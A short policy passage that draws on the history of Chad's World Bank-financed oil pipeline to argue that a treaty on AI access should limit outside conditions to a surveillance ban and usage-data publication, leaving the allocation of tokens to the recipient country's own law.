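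Chad's oil pipeline shows the limits of conditions set by outsiders. The World Bank helped finance it in 2000 after Chad passed a law reserving most of the oil revenue for priorities such as health and education, with a committee to oversee the spending. Once the revenue began to arrive, Chad amended the law to allow more spending on security. The Bank suspended its loans. In 2008 Chad repaid the pipeline financing early, and the Bank withdrew.

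A recipient of AI access would have less freedom than Chad, because the provider can stop the supply. But stopping it would also hurt the schools and clinics that the conditions were meant to help. The treaty could limit outside conditions to the surveillance ban and the publication of usage data, and leave the division of tokens to the recipient's law, which its citizens could enforce in its courts.
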